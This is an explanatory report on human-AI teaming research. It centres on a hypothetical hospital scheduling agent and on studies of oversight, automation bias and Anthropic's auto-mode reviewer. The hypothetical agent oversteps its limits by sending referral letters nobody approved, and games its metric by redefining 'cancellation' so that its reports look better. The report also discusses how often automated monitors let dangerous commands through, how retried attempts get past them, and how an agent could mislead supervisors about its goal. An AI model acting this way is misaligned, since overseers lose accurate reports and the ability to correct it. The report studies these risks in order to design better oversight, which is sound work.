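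This model doesn't cover an agent with its own goal, because every version of the game above gives the person and the machine the same payoff. The results therefore describe the favourable case. Even in that case, a machine may defer less often when it can tell the human more. Garber and colleagues construct games in which a machine always waits for approval, but almost never waits once it can send one additional message. Better communication never lowers what the pair can achieve together. But a hospital that asks its agent for fuller explanations can't assume the agent will leave more decisions to the manager.

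## Theory of teamwork: what teammates need to know about each other's goals

An off-switch game ends after one decision, but the theatre manager and the agent work together for months, and much of their coordination depends on things neither of them states. Researchers have studied how people manage this since the 1950s, in military units, submarine crews and Antarctic expeditions. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the National Academies' 2022 report, gives a common definition of a team as two or more individuals who have common goals and assigned roles, and who depend on one another's work. In this research a commander or an employer usually set the overall goal, so the findings explain how people coordinate on a goal better than how they cope when one of them replaces it.

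### What team members share

A shared mental model is the compatible understanding that team members have of the task, their roles and one another's likely actions. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) gives an example from brain surgery. A senior anaesthetist came back into the theatre mid-operation, looked at the monitors and said "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", or slow. From this the senior understood that the heart had slowed and that the junior's treatment had overshot. They could be so brief because both knew the procedure and each could take for granted what the other wanted for the patient.

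Teammates' knowledge can be compatible without being identical. A surgeon, for example, need not know the anaesthetist's doses. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, point out that sharing all information would be inefficient and would remove the reason for having separate team members. Each member needs to know enough to predict what the others will do and what information they will need. In the studies Lyons and colleagues review, better teams generally pass information on before anyone asks for it.

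Team situation awareness applies Endsley's three levels (perceiving, understanding, anticipating) to people whose work is connected. They need to share awareness only of things that affect more than one of them. If theatre 3 will be closed on Thursday, for example, the manager and the agent both have to know this, understand that it pushes eight hip replacements into the following week, and expect the agent to make room by moving minor operations. Shared mental models support all three levels because they guide what people notice, how they interpret it and what they expect next. When something unexpected happens, team members compare their understanding of it and adjust their models. The theory assumes that these models converge with repetition, which may not hold when the agent sets its own goals.

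### What each degree of goal-setting strains

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) lists four requirements for people or machines that work together. They must agree to cooperate, which the paper calls the Basic Compact. They must be able to predict each other, and to redirect each other when conditions change. They must also maintain common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

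The longer chapter on brain surgery and other joint work illustrates the compact with an example of two cars driving in convoy. Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice. Alice has to drive more slowly than usual and avoid complicated shortcuts. If Bob takes a wrong turn, she may conclude that he now knows the way and drive off, leaving him lost. Under the compact, either driver may leave the convoy, but only after telling the other.

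A fixed-rule scheduler mainly strains common ground. The software is easy to predict, but it cannot notice when its rule no longer fits what the hospital wants, so people have to repair every mismatch themselves. That is hard even when only people set the goals. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, describe three teams, including their own group at Microsoft Research. That group kept its goals in files that its AI agents consulted first. The researchers' intentions then changed in meetings, and 186 transcripts of those meetings were also on file, but the goal files often stayed as they were. In a machine-learning team, members believed they were pursuing the same objective but held slightly different views of what would count as success, and often nobody noticed until the next meeting. Three cases can't establish how common this is, but they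 show that a team can stop sharing a goal even when no machine has changed it.

An agent that chooses its own steps is harder to predict. Klein and colleagues noted that making a machine more adaptable may also make it less predictable, which, ironically, makes people reluctant to adapt to it. Airline pilots had already had this problem with flight management systems. They sometimes wondered what the automation was doing, why, and what it would do next. The article recommends that agents make their targets and upcoming actions obvious. An agent handling blood-test reminders could do this with one line in the manager's morning summary.

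A self-set goal strains the compact. When the agent takes up referrals, it starts work that the manager never agreed to, and it may neglect work that the manager is counting on. But Klein and colleagues argued that agents unable to represent or modify their goals would also interfere with coordination, because situations change. They asked for negotiation, in which the agent discloses its current and potential goals so that the right people can discuss them. By that standard, the agent's mistake was to write to the family doctors before raising the idea with anyone.

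Revising standing goals also damages common ground, and it can make the manager think a redirection has worked when it hasn't. The manager and the agent now mean different things by "cancellation". If the manager asks for fewer cancellations, the agent reduces what it counts as cancellations, and to the manager it appears to have obeyed. Limits imposed from outside are more reliable. Klein and colleagues recommend policies that regulate a system without needing its cooperation. A cap of six operations per theatre per day, for example, would work whatever the agent was trying to achieve.

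Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation foreseeable in 2004 could enter fully into such a compact. They thought future agents might, at best, join a team as a young child or a novice does. Today's agents can discuss goals in ordinary language, which removes part of that obstacle. But Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which language models generating dialogue did less than people to establish mutual understanding, and instead seemed to write as if it already existed. Also, an agent's statement that it accepts the hospital's goals does not commit it to acting on them later.

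### Three kinds of uncertainty

Lou, Lu, Raghu and Zhang (2026) build on this theory to argue that an agent's open-ended agency makes its teammates uncertain in three ways. Trajectory uncertainty concerns what the agent will do during a job, since it chooses and revises its steps as it goes. Epistemic uncertainty concerns what the agent produces. For example, a fluent explanation of last month's cancellations may rest on very little evidence. Regime uncertainty concerns what governs the agent from one job to the next, including its objectives, constraints and capabilities.

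Regime uncertainty is the closest of these to self-set goals, but it covers much more. A vendor may update the model, someone may edit the system prompt, or the agent may gain a new tool or accumulate memories that change what it prioritises. The manager would then be working with a changed teammate even though the agent had set no goal. The argument therefore applies to ordinary products in 2026, and a change in an agent's behaviour is weak evidence that it chose a new aim.

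Lou and colleagues think team situation awareness is still a good guide to what people must know. Its three levels are still perception, comprehension and projection, but what each covers changes. The manager has to perceive when the work has changed direction, as well as read each output. To comprehend the work, the manager has to check whether how the agent has divided up the problem still fits the hospital's purpose. The manager also has to project whether the agent's priorities will hold. The agent needs its own version of each level, including a model of what the manager wants. Lou and colleagues want systems to produce structured records of what they attended to, what intent they inferred and which futures they considered.

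The link between the two sides is what they call projection congruence. It is high when the person and the AI expect similar courses of events *and* give similar weights to competing objectives. Lou and colleagues leave the choice of a metric to future research, but they want it to compare whole distributions of expectations. One simple candidate is the overlap

$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i),$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the manager and the agent give to outcome $i$. Suppose the manager thinks the agent's next project will be better reminders (0.7), faster theatre cleaning (0.2) or referrals (0.1), and the agent's own plans give 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. The overlap is $0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5$, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The same sum works for priorities. If the manager puts 0.9 of the weight on cancellations and 0.1 on regional waiting times, and the agent puts 0.6 and 0.4,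 the overlap is 0.7.

The two numbers should be kept separate. A manager who correctly expects the agent to do something unwelcome scores high on the forecast and low on the priorities, but is in a far better position to intervene than one who broadly shares the agent's priorities and cannot predict its next action. The agent's side is also hard to measure, because its stated plan may not match the computation that drives its actions, and the techniques Lou and colleagues suggest for looking inside a model give only approximations.

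### How regular meetings can widen a gap

In *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025) expected continuous feedback to keep shared awareness up to date. Eleven months later, the same four researchers argued that feedback can have the opposite effect. They describe several mechanisms, and a hypothetical quarter at the hospital shows how these could combine.

| Month | Operations cancelled on the day | Of these, new date within two weeks | Failures in the agent's report |
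|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| February | 44 | 24 | 20 |
| March | 52 | 42 | 10 |

At the January review, the manager remarks that the worst cases are patients who go home without a new date. The agent gives this remark so much weight that it stops counting patients who get a new date within two weeks. By the time the manager next looks, the agent has built a month of timetables around the new measure. Lou and colleagues use the term "asynchronous updating" for cases like this, where the agent revises its model of the task faster than people can follow.

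Cancellations that quickly get a new date no longer count against the agent, so it books the theatres more tightly. Its February report shows 20 failures. The manager compares this with January's 40, starts the discussion from the new figure, and doesn't look further. This is anchoring, which experiments have found in people who receive advice from algorithms. The manager then congratulates the agent, which treats the praise as evidence that its new measure is right, although its own report prompted the praise. Lou and colleagues call this loop feedback endogeneity.

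In March the nurses complain about crowded mornings, and the manager asks the agent to get the monthly figure below 15. This would have been a sensible correction in January, but now the agent can satisfy it by finding new dates faster and filling the lists even more. Lou and colleagues use the term corrective obsolescence for a correction that goes out of date along with the goal it was meant for. The March report shows 10 failures, although the hospital has sent 52 patients home.

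All three meetings ended in agreement. Lou and colleagues warn that fast agreement can mean a team has settled too early on one view of the task. A count from the theatre's own register, which the agent does not write, would have exposed the problem in February.

These mechanisms are not equally dangerous. Lou and colleagues give no equation, but a simple one separates them. Let $d_t$ be the gap between the two sides' objectives at meeting $t$, $s$ the distance the agent's objective moves between meetings, and $c$ the share of the gap that a meeting closes:

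$$d_{t+1} = (1-c)\,d_t + s.$$

If $s = 2$ and each meeting closes half the gap ($c = 0.5$), the gap settles at $s/c = 4$. If anchoring reduces $c$ to 0.1, the gap settles at 20, though the meetings still help. The gap grows without limit only if $c$ is zero or negative, meaning that meetings leave it unchanged or widen it. Asynchronous updating raises $s$. Praise for a misleading report, or a correction that backfires, can push $c$ below zero. A changing objective therefore makes conversation harmful only if the agent also learns from reactions that its own reports have shaped. An independent measure would break that loop.

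### Trust, control and what would refute the argument

Trust could fail in a similar way. Fluent, responsive output makes an agent seem competent, and Lou and colleagues expect trust based on that impression to collapse abruptly when people notice an inconsistency. When an agent changes its priorities, some teammates may find it attentive and others unreliable. For example, the surgeons whose lists the agent has filled might be pleased with it while the nurses have stopped believing its reports.

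For control, the paper introduces the term "oversight decoupling" for cases where people share an accurate picture of the task and have formal authority over the agent, but can't see how its way of deciding has changed. Lou and colleagues therefore want agents to receive authority in stages. An agent might need fresh permission before it extends a plan beyond its original scope, commits resources irreversibly or delegates work to outside systems. The scope rule would require permission for the referral letters, but probably not for the redefined cancellation.

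The paper is a theoretical commentary that reports no experiment, and no data show that the mechanisms it describes operate together in a real team. Researchers could test its prediction by having people work for several months with agents whose objectives adapt, and with otherwise identical agents whose objectives stay fixed. At every meeting, both people and agents would record what they expected next and how they ranked the objectives. The central claim would be wrong if projection congruence rose as reliably with the adaptive agents as with the fixed ones, even when the agents wrote the reports and learned from people's reactions.

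One team that converged would not settle whether the theory is right, because Lou and colleagues say only that iteration can amplify divergence under some conditions. They list those conditions as an open question, and until someone identifies them, almost any single result will be compatible with the theory. The study would also have to be long. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with one of two AI agents for five weeks, and the teams that at first rated their collaboration lower later rated it higher. These ratings don't measure whether the two sides expect the same future, but the reversal is a reason to distrust studies that last an afternoon.

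### Teammate or tool

Some researchers think it is a mistake to apply team theory to machines at all. *What's in a Name?* (2026) observes that use of the term AI "teammate" has outpaced the evidence for it, and *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025) is a set of essays on the question. Much of this debate concerns interface design when a system's goals are assigned, but once the system picks its own goals, the debate also concerns who is entitled to pick them.

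Lyons and colleagues defend the idea of human-machine teaming by comparing two machines. A pilot sets an autopilot's heading and altitude much like someone choosing a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone instead of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but the drone has to make decisions that nobody can check in advance. Unless pilots had some belief that the drone was on their side, they would constantly monitor and second-guess it. Lyons and colleagues say such a team needs five things: a machine with the capability and authority to act, communication, a way for people to understand the machine's intent, shared mental models, and interdependent work.

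Lyons and colleagues limit the authority of a human-autonomy team to act. The team takes its strategic goals from the organisation it belongs to, and they say it may be inappropriate to expect it to evaluate goals broadly. It should instead consider nearer goals within the organisation's hierarchy. The blood-test reminders fit easily, but referrals would fit only if the hospital had already decided it wanted to influence them. So a leading argument for AI teammates gives little support to a teammate that changes its own purpose.

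The National Academies also say people should stay in charge, for ethical and practical reasons. In their view, calling an AI system a teammate does not give it equal authority or responsibility. Military units have long worked with animals, and a search dog can be essential to a rescue team without helping to decide which building to search. The National Academies conceded in 2022 that AI systems fell well short of being effective teammates, but found the term useful for describing what such systems would have to do.

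Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, go further and treat control itself as something that people and machines produce together. They see supervisory control as mostly negative, since people step in when something has gone wrong, and want positive control, in which people contribute to the system's behaviour throughout. This requires shared representations of the task, good communication, conventions that develop through practice, and commitment, by which they mean locking in a behaviour so that others can rely on it. Commitment is the most useful of these when an AI system sets its own goals. If the agent had committed to one definition of a cancellation until the end of the quarter, changing it in February would have been a visible breach.

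One difficulty with their proposal is that, if the manager and the agent produce control jointly, an agent that changes its goals also changes part of what controls it. Tsamados and colleagues were writing about models that needed frequent prompting and checking, which forced people to stay involved. A manager has far fewer chances to contribute when an agent works alone for a day. Lou and colleagues add that shared norms and accountability restrain human teammates who change their plans, but don't restrain agents in the same way.

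The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the teammate metaphor. In *Human Centered AI* (2021), he wants people to steer AI towards their own values instead of accepting control by algorithms they can't see or influence. He prefers terms such as "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances". One of his examples is the da Vinci surgical system, whose instruments a surgeon guides from a console. According to *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of this debate, the teammate metaphor makes it unclear who is responsible, while the tool metaphor leads designers to make responsibility clear.

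On this view, an agent that starts its own referral project is a badly designed tool, and the hospital should either remove that ability or have the agent list suggestions and wait for a person to pick one. This makes it clear who is responsible for the letters. It helps less if the hospital bought the agent to find problems that nobody had thought to assign, because someone must then judge the suggestions, and the manager still needs to know what the agent counts as an improvement to predict what it will do.

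In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue for machines that are better at teamwork, which sets them apart from Shneiderman, although they also attack the belief that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Three of the four also worked on the "Ten Challenges" article. They distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. People trust a machine too much when they give it more freedom than its abilities justify. They can also give it too little, as when NASA engineers micromanaged the early Mars rovers because failure would have been so costly.

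Bradshaw and colleagues note that some researchers define autonomy as generating one's own goals. In Bradshaw and colleagues' terms, the agent's good record with timetables shows that it is self-sufficient at scheduling, but does not justify letting it be self-directed in choosing goals. They also insist that only people can be held responsible for consequences and only people decide how to delegate authority. When a machine takes over a task, the person's job becomes setting goals and monitoring progress, so an agent that also sets goals takes over part of that remaining job.

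Advocates of teaming and Shneiderman would both have held the referral letters until a person approved them. Advocates of teaming would want the agent to propose the project and negotiate over it, while Shneiderman's approach would have it wait for a request or offer options. After the redefined cancellation, advocates of teaming would look for a breakdown in common ground and try to repair it, while Shneiderman's approach would treat the agent as faulty equipment and take it out of service. Repair makes sense only if the hospital can verify that it worked. Otherwise, withdrawing the agent is safer.

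Existing studies don't show which approach works better for agents with their own goals. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five very different kinds of team and doubted that findings transfer between them. According to the summary in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026), nearly half of that literature is about an assistant that acts only after the user does. Hughes and Habli also ask what it means to share a goal with an AI, and whether that goal belongs to the task or to the team. They borrow a classification from psychology in which choosing a direction and aligning members' goals are functions of leadership. By that standard, a scheduler that decides the hospital should work on referrals has taken on part of the manager's role, so calling it a teammate understates the change as much as calling it a tool does.

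## Experiments on people who supervise AI or work beside it

In almost every experiment on people and automation, the researchers choose a goal, explain it to the participants and build a machine to pursue it, which makes performance easy to score. But the results mostly show how well people notice a machine doing its assigned job badly, and very few show whether they notice it pursuing a different goal. The results are still relevant to the theatre manager's problem, because someone who approves an obviously harmful action is unlikely to question a polite letter that serves the wrong goal.

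### What people lose as machines do more

Complacency means checking a reliable machine less than its failures warrant. Automation bias means that people let the machine's output replace their own judgement, so they follow bad advice or miss a problem because no alarm sounded. Both become more dangerous as the machine does more of the work.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A higher degree meant that the machine took over a later stage of the work, such as deciding instead of analysing, or did more within one stage. Few experiments reported the size of their effects, so the team ranked the conditions within each one and used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1.

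| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation went with better routine work but worse recovery from failures. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has further to fall. The effect was strongest in the six experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In those experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with recovery. This is likely because people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of the situation.

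The correlation of −0.90 is based on rankings, so it means that people with more automation almost always recovered worse, but the difference could be small. The evidence on situation awareness is also mixed, since four of the 11 experiments found no effect and two found an improvement.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept the meta-analysis's choice of experiments as reasonable, but they doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in a complex workplace. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory results, so researchers should study complex settings directly and draw design principles from them. A hospital fits their idea of a complex system better than a laboratory task with two or three displays does.

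None of the 18 experiments tested whether people lose track even more when a machine chooses the goals as well as the actions. The experiments varied how much of a fixed job the machine did. In the recovery tests, the automation stopped and people had to take over, whereas an agent that changes its goal keeps running.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a developer's computer. By default, it originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company therefore built "auto mode", in which a second AI system reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

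Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares this automated reviewer with people. The company hired 1,053 developers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The developers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the developer approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

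The developers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, and auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which the two disagreed, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Developer approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

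Requiring approval from both the developers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode stopped alone. If the developers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it let through. They refused only six, perhaps because those 116 commands also looked more harmless to people. Adding a human check to the automated one therefore helps even less than the 13.6 per cent would suggest.

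Planting only one dangerous command per session keeps such commands rare, as they are in ordinary work. A developer who saw five in an hour would start watching for more. With 1,053 answers, the overall rate is precise to within about two percentage points.

But one answer per person can't show why people failed. Perhaps every developer pays attention about one time in seven, in which case fewer prompts would help. Or perhaps one developer in seven reads everything and the others read nothing, in which case choosing the right reviewers would help. Developers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This suggests fatigue, though some of the fall could occur because people who click quickly also see more prompts.

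The comparison also counts only missed harmful commands. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the same developers refused, and a developer who refused every command would have scored 100 per cent without getting any work done. The developers might also have read more carefully if they had something of their own to lose, such as a database, although knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful than usual.

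Anthropic sells the product it tested. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that it still let 11 per cent of the commands through. He wants more independent confirmation of a related result, in which none of 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's newest models with malicious text succeeded in auto mode.

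BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a less favourable result from a test of an earlier version. The testers ran 128 scenarios that varied, among other things, in how much damage the agent could do, and examined 253 actions. Auto mode failed to block 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, or 81 per cent. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable ones. This is a second-hand account of older software, so its figure does not correct the 89 per cent. Anthropic's test also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas many of the actions counted as bad in this one were the right kind of action on too large a scale. Referral letters that nobody asked for are more like the second group.

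A single planted command also reveals little about an agent that keeps trying. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another way to reach its goal. Suppose that each new attempt is equally harmful and has an independent 11 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.89^3 \approx 0.30,$$

and for ten attempts it is about 0.69. Anthropic limits this by returning to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session. The decision then goes to the kind of reviewer who missed 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, although a person who has just seen three blocks has good reason to read the fourth request properly.

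The findings on attention should also apply to agents that set their own goals, since clicking through prompts is tiring whatever the agent is trying to do. The automated reviewer's success may apply less well, because the reviewer works partly by comparing an action with what the user asked for. Inside Anthropic, for example, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer caught the mismatch. If the agent had written its own goal, the reviewer would have needed a record of the original request to find a mismatch.

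### Checking a plan before the agent acts

Supervisors might do better by reviewing plans, because a new goal is easier to see in a plan than in a single command. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans they see but only 3 per cent of the permission prompts, which suggests that they read plans more closely. These rates don't measure whether users reject the right plans.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) studied 248 people who used language-model agents for everyday jobs such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the researchers varied how much people could take part in each stage. They scored how well a person's trust matched whether the agent was right, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was 0.50 for plans and 0.64 for execution. A wrong plan can still look sensible, but people can check the dates, prices and names that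 execution produces.

Taking part in planning or execution made no significant difference to how much people said they trusted the system. But taking part in planning changed how demanding, rushed and frustrating they found the work, and taking part in execution changed how much effort they felt they had made and how well they thought they had done. When people intervened during execution, they mostly specified the action themselves (445 times). They also gave the agent feedback 91 times before an action and 163 times after one.

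All of these people knew what they wanted because the researchers had given them the task. The theatre manager could learn about the referral letters from a plan, or from the checkpoints that Simões-Marques proposes, but not about the redefined cancellation.

### Trained operators and everyone else

Researchers found the lumberjack effect in trained operators who did one kind of work. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, point out that generative AI has untrained users and works on almost any subject. It also performs all four stages of a task at once, from gathering information to specifying the action, for nearly a billion people. They consider it an open question whether the classical effects persist, grow or change under these conditions.

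People who ask an AI system about a subject they don't know can't easily check the answer, which should make complacency worse. But they can't lose a skill they never learned, so the part of the effect that comes from lack of practice might disappear. The "trained operators" in the older evidence also weren't all professionals. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis, the participants were students who had practised the task beforehand.

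Today's users are often new to supervising agents even when they know AI well. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students who had all used ChatGPT delegated work to OpenClaw, an agent that can send emails, write files and run commands. Twelve had some experience with tools that act on a user's behalf, mostly from using them a few times, and none had used OpenClaw. The study separates the complaint that an agent's output was wrong from the complaint that it exceeded its authority. An agent that sets its own goal can exceed its authority even when its output is correct.

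The theatre manager falls between the two groups, with years of training in timetables but none in regional referral policy. The classical findings therefore apply best to the agent's original job. Once the agent starts working on referrals, the manager is more like the untrained users Pak and colleagues describe, and may not know enough to tell a good letter from a harmful one.

### The synthetic pilot

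Much of the experimental evidence on teamwork, as distinct from supervision, comes from one flight simulation. Three people in a laboratory fly a simulated remotely piloted plane over a series of targets and photograph them. The navigator supplies the route, the pilot controls height and speed, and the photographer adjusts the camera and tells the others whether each picture is good. Each has information the others need, and they communicate by text. Nancy Cooke, Mustafa Demir, Nathan McNeese and others used this task to study what happens when software replaces the human pilot.

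Believing that a teammate is synthetic can change how a team works, even when the teammate's abilities stay the same. *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate* (Cooke and Myers, 2013) compared teams who thought their third member, the pilot, was a person in another place with teams who thought it was a synthetic agent. In both cases the pilot was a person. The paper's preliminary observation was that people ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it curtly. In fuller results from this line of research, people who believed the pilot was synthetic liked it more, reported less workload and gave it more suggestions, but their teams planned less and handled the targets less efficiently.

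The researchers then used a real software pilot, built on a computer model of human thinking called ACT-R, and ran ten teams in each of three conditions. According to a summary by Lyons and colleagues, teams with the software pilot performed as well as all-human teams of novices and worse than teams with an expert in one role. They also volunteered less information, a weakness in a task where good teammates anticipate each other's needs. A related experiment found that synthetic teammates were slower to respond when conditions changed.

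The agent's passivity also made the whole team's communication rigid. Teams with an expert pilot were flexible without being chaotic, and performed best. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review that draws on this work, reports that teams with synthetic members are worse at sharing awareness of unexpected events and at reorganising afterwards.

A language model in 2026 writes far more fluently than the ACT-R pilot and readily offers information, so the pilot's weakness in communication may be out of date. The tendency of people to pick up a machine's habits is more likely to last. If the hospital's agent never mentions its aims, the nurses and the manager may also stop mentioning theirs. But every member of these teams, including the software, worked towards good photographs, so the experiments measured how people coordinate with a partner that communicates poorly but shares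 their goal.

### When two are better than one

Larger reviews show how much depends on the task. Thomas O'Neill and colleagues reviewed 76 empirical studies of human-autonomy teams in 2022, many of them simulated missions like the one above. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues reviewed 104 studies from 2015 to 2025 and found that research has shifted since 2020 from demonstrations in controlled settings towards applied work with higher stakes. They conclude that teams work best when people can form accurate expectations of the AI and adjust how much they delegate as the work proceeds. They did not formally grade the studies' quality, because the designs varied too much for one scale. Researchers most often examined performance, followed by trust, transparency, decision-making and team processes, and the source of the team's goal was not among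 these most-studied aspects.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone compared people working with AI against the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. On average, the combination did slightly worse. It tended to fall short when making decisions and did better when creating content. The combination outperformed the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

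In field experiments from 2025, Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned more than two thousand people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People working with agents produced more per person and wrote better text, while human pairs made better images. When the researchers ran the advertisements online, ads from both kinds of team performed about equally well. The agents could act directly on the shared work, so the study resembles real work with agents more closely than experiments in which an AI system only gives advice.

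Both results depend on a measure chosen in advance, such as the share of correct decisions or the number of clicks. "Better than either alone" is meaningful only if the people and the machine are tested on the same measure. The hospital could test its manager and its agent this way on cancelled operations, but not yet on referrals, because it has no agreed measure for them.

### When the partner's goal differs

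Researchers have run few experiments in which an AI partner's goal conflicts with the person's, and fewer in which that goal changes partway through. In the experiments closest to this report's topic, the researchers built the conflict into the system, so the AI did not set its own goal. These experiments show how people react when they can see the conflict and when a partner suddenly stops working for the team.

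The clearest design is in Attig, Winzer and colleagues (2026), *Understanding successful human–AI teaming*. They asked 182 people to find and correct factual errors in short encyclopaedia articles with the help of four chatbots, which they presented in random order. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, give further details of the same experiment. Each person completed three articles with each chatbot. All four ran on the same language model, GPT-4o Mini, with different instructions:

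| Chatbot | Helped to correct errors | What it did unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Focused | Yes | Nothing |
| Augmented | Yes | Supplied sources for its corrections |
| Conflicted | Yes | Simplified the text, against the user's goal |
| Failed | No | Implied that it could correct spelling |

The Augmented and Conflicted chatbots both did the assigned job and took a further step on their own initiative, but only the Augmented chatbot's step served the person's purpose. People rated the Augmented chatbot above the Focused one, which kept strictly to the request, and above the two that failed to meet their goals. This suggests that they did not simply dislike unrequested actions. The ratings covered cooperation, warmth, competence, usefulness, trustworthiness and how easily people could follow what the chatbot was doing. Attig and colleagues conclude that people welcome an AI system's autonomy only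 as long as it does not undermine their own goals.

In the hospital, this result suggests that the manager would prefer an agent that sends blood-test reminders to one that waits for instructions. It also suggests that the referral letters would annoy the manager if they seemed to get in the way of the timetable. But the experiment measured how people judge a conflict they can see, since anyone who has just read an article can tell that a chatbot has simplified it. The manager cannot see that the agent has changed what counts as a cancellation, so an agent whose monthly report keeps improving looks like the Augmented chatbot.

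*Constraints-of-Thought* (2025) tested an even sharper conflict in a smaller study. Eighteen people described a strategy for Risk, a board game about conquering territory, and then compared three planning systems. One followed the strategy, one ignored it and one worked against it. People rated the first as significantly better aligned with what they had written, and their trust also differed significantly across the three. The sample is too small to establish how large such differences would be elsewhere. The participants also had an advantage that many supervisors lack, because they had just written down their strategy and could compare each move with it. A manager who wrote "reduce cancellations" a year ago has a vaguer standard and remembers it less clearly.

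An agent can also share a person's goal and still do more than the person wants. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) examined what happens when an agent that acts without being asked misjudges how much to intervene. With the quality of the work held constant, participants chose the agent that respected their preferred depth of involvement in 88.3 per cent of comparisons. Their trust stayed high while the agent kept to that preference and fell when it repeatedly did not. Trust did not necessarily recover when the agent returned to the preferred behaviour, and one participant thought an agent would need a long run of good actions to make up for a single wrong one.

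After the hospital discovers the referral letters, an engineer might restore the agent's old goal in an afternoon, but the surgeons and nurses could go on checking its timetables for months. That extra checking may be wise, because the agent has already changed its goal once. It is wasteful only if the hospital has good evidence that the repair worked and can't convince the staff.

### Reading a goal from behaviour

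A supervisor who can't rely on an agent's account of its goal has to infer the goal from its behavior. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (2024) studied this in a simple game with nearly 1,000 people recruited online. In one experiment, participants knew the goal and had to reach it without colliding with the AI agent. In another, they watched recordings of agents and guessed each agent's goal. In a third, they chose their own moves alongside an agent without being told its goal.

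The researchers modelled what people would infer from an agent's movements and used the model to design an agent that took those inferences into account, which improved the pair's performance. A small detour can help if it makes the destination obvious to a partner early. At the hospital, an agent might start any new line of work with its most recognisable step, such as asking the manager for a list of family doctors, before doing anything that looks like routine scheduling.

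Guessing was feasible because the game had a short list of possible destinations. An agent that invents goals is not limited to a list that its supervisor knows. It could also, in principle, use a model of what people infer to mislead them, by appearing to still pursue its old goal. An independent record, such as the theatre's register, would help guard against this.

### A teammate that changes sides

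The experiment closest to testing a goal that changes midway is *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, which used a simulated aircraft. A trained experimenter in a separate room played the synthetic pilot, using a restricted vocabulary to sound like a computer. Teams flew ten 40-minute missions in two sessions, a week or two apart. The researchers sometimes made a display fail, and sometimes had the pilot give false information or take a wrong action. In the final mission, a simulated cyber-attack took over the pilot, which then misled the team about where the aircraft was going.

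As the missions went on, the teams got better at overcoming display failures but worse at overcoming the pilot's own failures. They also coped poorly with the hijacking. People learned with practice what a failed display looked like. False information from the pilot is harder to catch because the team normally relies on the pilot for that information.

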